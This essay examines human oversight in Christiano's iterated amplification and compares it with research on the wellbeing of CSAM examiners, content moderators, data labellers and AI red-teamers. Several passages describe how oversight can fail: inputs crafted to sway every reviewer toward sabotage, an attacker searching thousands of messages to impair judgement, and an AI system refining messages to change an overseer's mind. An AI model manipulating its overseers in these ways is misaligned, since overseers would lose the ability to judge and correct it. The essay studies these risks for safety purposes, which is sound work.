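Iterated amplification is one proposal for supervising AI systems that can produce proofs, programs and plans nobody has time to check in full. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones and gives them to AI assistants, which researchers have trained to answer as that person would. The researchers then train a new system to directly give the answer that the person and assistants reach together, and this system becomes the assistant for the next round. For example, a person judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe might have one assistant work out the daily dose, another look up the limit for a child, and a third compare the two. A mistake in any of these answers could make the final judgment wrong.

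Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed the scheme, discusses how it could fail in *Universality and Security Amplification*. If one participant goes wrong by chance, the others can outvote them. But some inputs might mislead anyone who reads them. Christiano calls these attacks, meaning messages that make a person or an AI assistant stop cooperating. His example is a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If ten copies of the same person read it, all ten would try to sabotage the project, so adding reviewers would not help.

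Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 small judgements, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and one wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong. The answer will be wrong about 63% of the time. If three people make each judgement, their mistakes are independent and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 0.3%, but it stays at 63% if all three make the same mistakes.

Christiano's remedy is to cut questions into pieces too small to carry an attack. Alignment researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight, because each overseer takes in very little information. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person can study a whole item for minutes or hours. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that none of about 100 million (10⁸) possible questions contains an attack, but would not assume this of 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word questions, and the number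 reaches 10³⁰ at seven or eight words.

These figures are intuitions, but people could test the lower one. Christiano calculates that one person inventing a question every 30 seconds could try about 200,000 a year, and ten people 2 million. Those ten people would need 50 years to try 100 million questions. He expects a deliberate search to find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make the job much shorter.

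Splitting material into small pieces also removes context. Christiano accepts that a translation will be worse if no translator sees a whole sentence. CSAM would be hard to divide for the same reason. The Dutch raters often relied on a picture's pose and framing, or on knowing the series it came from, and someone who saw only one corner would have little of this information.

A disturbing item could do damage without being an attack in Christiano's sense. An overseer who feels sick might skim the item or look away while still wanting to give the right answer. Research on examiners is relevant to this milder failure because, in interviews, examiners describe avoidance, numbness and cynicism, but not a wish to sabotage the work.

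### What the jobs have in common

Some examiners already judge what AI systems produce. IWF's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* describes a site hosting chatbot characters, where analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM between June 1 and August 7, 2025. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) covers AI-generated CSAM at length, drawing mainly on the organisation's own expertise. The analysts had to decide whether images were illegal, not whether an AI system had behaved as its makers intended. But many people who rate a model's output do much the same task, applying written rules to an item and choosing a label.

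Investigators and people who oversee AI systems both have to look at the material they judge, because nobody can responsibly approve something they have not seen. Their mistakes can also spread far beyond one item. If an examiner mislabels a file and its hash is added to a list, every copy of that file gets the same wrong label. Similarly, a model trained on an overseer's wrong rating may repeat the error in its answers to many users.

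Organisations in both fields can ask several people to judge the same item. Blind review stops reviewers from copying one another, but it does little to prevent shared mistakes on an item that affects them all in the same way. Of the 22 people whom Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed, 14 found content that violates norms highly disturbing. If distress makes people less accurate, reviewers' mistakes would cluster on the files that upset nearly everyone, and a second opinion would help least on those files.

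This is the closest parallel in CSAM work to Christiano's problem, but nobody appears to have tested for it. An agency could do that by comparing how often examiners agree about more disturbing files with how often they agree about less disturbing but equally ambiguous ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CSAM upsets people, but offenders do not make it to impair an examiner's judgement. An attacker could try thousands of messages on an overseer, or on an AI model of one, and keep whichever impaired judgement most. Even if ordinary disturbing files lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, a message selected this way could do far more harm.

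The timescale also differs, since STS lasts for weeks or months, whereas an overseer in an amplification scheme might read one short item and answer within a minute. Studies of momentary stress are more relevant to that situation, but those of child protection workers and fingerprint examiners gave mixed results.

Short items can still add up to a lot of exposure. At 30 seconds per question, a full-time overseer would answer 960 in an eight-hour day. If many of them were disturbing, the job would look much more like an examiner's.

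Examiners usually know what kind of material they are about to see, but this gives them limited protection. Denk-Florea and colleagues' interviewees often guessed wrongly about which content would affect them. Some AI workers get even less warning. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that some crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, label and moderate high-risk content with little or no notice that it may be disturbing. Crowdworkers are also less likely than employees to have mental health support or a human resources department.

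Many examiners believe their work protects children, and they can discuss it with colleagues. People who review content for technology companies often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which may leave them more isolated. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 content moderators recruited through international contractors. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, those who had talked about their job with more people had fewer PTSD symptoms (β = −0.21). The relationship was about as strong in a smaller American sample (β = −0.22), but not statistically significant. As with examiners, the symptoms may cause people to talk less, rather than the other way around.

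### Reading compared with looking

Most research on examiners concerns images and videos, while people who oversee language models mostly read text. *AURA* reports a 2023 survey of 67 people who moderate, label or test content. Text was the most common medium in all three kinds of work. For example, 32 of the 36 people who labelled data worked with text, and 20 worked with images.

Examiners read disturbing material as well. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Walk A Mile In Their Shoes*, discusses how messages, descriptions and AI prompts affect digital forensic investigators psychologically. The article is practitioner opinion and gives no basis for comparing the effects of text and images. It fits the earlier example of the analyst who struggled with a victim's detailed report.

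Mel Slater and colleagues recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality, asking people to give electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she made a mistake. Participants knew the learner was not real, but they showed physical signs of stress even when they communicated with her only by text, and stronger signs when they could see and hear her (cited in Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025, *When Testing AI Tests Us*). They were acting out harm rather than judging it, so a reviewer who only reads might react less.

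Readers may also picture what they read. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who used mental imagery more in everyday life had more PTSD symptoms (β = 0.22). The association was not significant in the American sample (β = 0.14), so this is only weak evidence that vivid imagination makes people more vulnerable.

Text may upset people less than images do and still be the greater danger in an amplification scheme, because a misleading argument usually needs words. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines image filters as protection for moderators. These filters have no exact equivalent for a written argument, since paraphrasing it could remove what the overseer has to judge.

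### Content moderators

Commercial content moderators resemble most people who rate AI output more closely than examiners do. They apply a company's rules to text, images and video, often spending only 10 to 30 seconds on each decision. Some posts use coded language, so moderators also have to work out when an innocent-looking post means something else.

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. With an 80% response rate, volunteer bias is less of a concern than usual. About 77% of the moderators encountered hate speech and 34% encountered CSAM. Of those surveyed, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range on a questionnaire about general distress.

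Other figures for moderators need more caution. Three papers give different results for what appears to be the same earlier survey by Spence's team. Spence and DeMarco report moderate-to-severe distress in 34.6% of respondents, Gauthier and colleagues cite 53% with clinical levels of distress, and Pendse and colleagues cite 93.1% with moderate-to-severe distress. The 34.6% figure is the safest to use because it comes from Spence's own team.

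Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. The survey measured exposure to content that moderators themselves found distressing, so if two people worked through identical queues, the one who was more easily upset would report more exposure.

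Gauthier and colleagues instead asked moderators how many hours a day they spent sorting potentially distressing content. As in the survey of 500 examiners, the number of hours did not significantly predict symptoms. But most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on this work, so the study could not show how longer exposure would affect symptoms.

Gauthier and colleagues also checked the questionnaires against clinical interviews, which researchers have almost never done with examiners. Of 19 American moderators, five (26%) scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, but only one (5%) met the criteria in an interview. Part of the gap may be because the questionnaire also picked up symptoms from traumas outside work. With so few people, the true rate by interview could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Still, the result supports treating examiners' questionnaire scores as signs of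 distress rather than diagnoses.

Avoidant coping appears to be linked to symptoms in both jobs. Moderators who coped through denial, distraction or substance use had more symptoms in both studies, much as in the study of US marshals' staff. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, which included people in other technology jobs, avoidant coping also predicted PTSD symptoms three months later, although that analysis covered only about 25 people.

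Neither study measured whether distressed moderators made worse decisions. One content worker interviewed for *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful material "can cloud" judgement, and some examiners had similar worries about becoming desensitised. Pendse and colleagues also cite reports of moderators who adopted the fringe views they were reviewing. These cases are the closest that any of these jobs comes to an attack in Christiano's sense, because the content changed what the reviewers believed. The reports do not establish how often this happens.

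### Data labellers

Data labellers have the most similar task, since rating a model's answers for training is a form of labelling. But much of the evidence about them concerns ordinary material. For example, Gauthier and colleagues compared their American moderators with 26 labellers and technical support workers recruited because they did not expect distressing content.

About 15% of this comparison group and 26% of the moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in PTSD severity appeared much larger in the interviews (d = 1.50), but interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. They counted just one such person in the comparison group, so the others' scores of zero do not show that they had no symptoms.

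Customer support work can also be stressful, so it is an imperfect baseline. Among the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. Their company offered moderators a specially designed wellbeing service, so the improvement may reflect better support from the company rather than easier work.

Labelling is also changing. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as software takes over routine labelling, people are left with more complex and sensitive content, such as hate speech and descriptions of trauma. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data between June 2021 and August 2024, so labellers who now review difficult AI output may have little in common with that comparison group.

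Labellers and moderators are not clearly separate groups. In the survey for *AURA*, 25 of the 67 workers did more than one of the three kinds of work. An overseer might both rate a model's answers and try to provoke worse ones.

### Red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make AI models produce harmful output so that developers can fix the problem. Their work is closer to an adversarial setting than that of the other groups, but they attack the model, whereas Christiano worries about messages that attack the overseer.

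Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries an extra psychological risk because the worker helps create the harmful material. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would, record the model's output, and start again. The worker can feel guilty as well as disturbed. Researchers call such distress moral injury when it comes from acting against deeply held beliefs. Studies of American veterans, a distant parallel, found that those who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers allowed for differences in exposure to violence.

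Insulting a chatbot is different from killing a person. Pendse and colleagues rely on comparisons with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, and on earlier accounts from red-teamers, rather than on a new survey of red-teamers. They note that participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the task. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

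The survey for *AURA* included only nine red-teamers. Their median exposure was 15 hours a week, and their median stretch was 1.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. In interviews, workers suggested that success could make them feel worse about themselves, because they had got the model to generate something harmful. One found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts and think, "I didn't come up with this." Examiners don't have this problem because they did not create the files they view.

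### Which findings carry over

Examiners are most comparable to overseers who study ambiguous items carefully and may have to defend their decisions. Moderators are a better comparison for people who rate AI output quickly and in bulk. Studying these groups does not test how people would cope with messages that an AI system had refined to change their judgement.

| Finding | Does it transfer to overseers? | Reason |
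|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree most about borderline items | Yes | Unclear categories cause disagreement whatever the material |
| Reviewers may follow a vote they can see | Yes | People can defer to a colleague on any kind of item |
| A high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis | Yes | Gauthier and colleagues found a large gap between questionnaires and interviews among moderators |
| People who cope through avoidance have more symptoms | Probably | Studies of police staff and moderators point the same way |
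| The amount viewed predicts symptoms poorly | Perhaps | Results for moderators conflict, and few studies cover very heavy exposure |
| Control and respect at work go with fewer symptoms | Perhaps | Workplace culture was related to moderators' depression, but crowdworkers may have no regular workplace |
| Trauma symptoms go with lower ratings of risk | Perhaps | The evidence comes from child protection and social workers, and is mixed |
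| About 20 to 30% have high or severe symptoms | No | Overseers differ too much in their material, hours and support |
| Muting or blurring can reduce exposure | Not for text | An overseer has to read the words to judge them |
| Examiners stay committed to the work despite distress | Not under attack | Nobody designed the files to turn examiners against their task |
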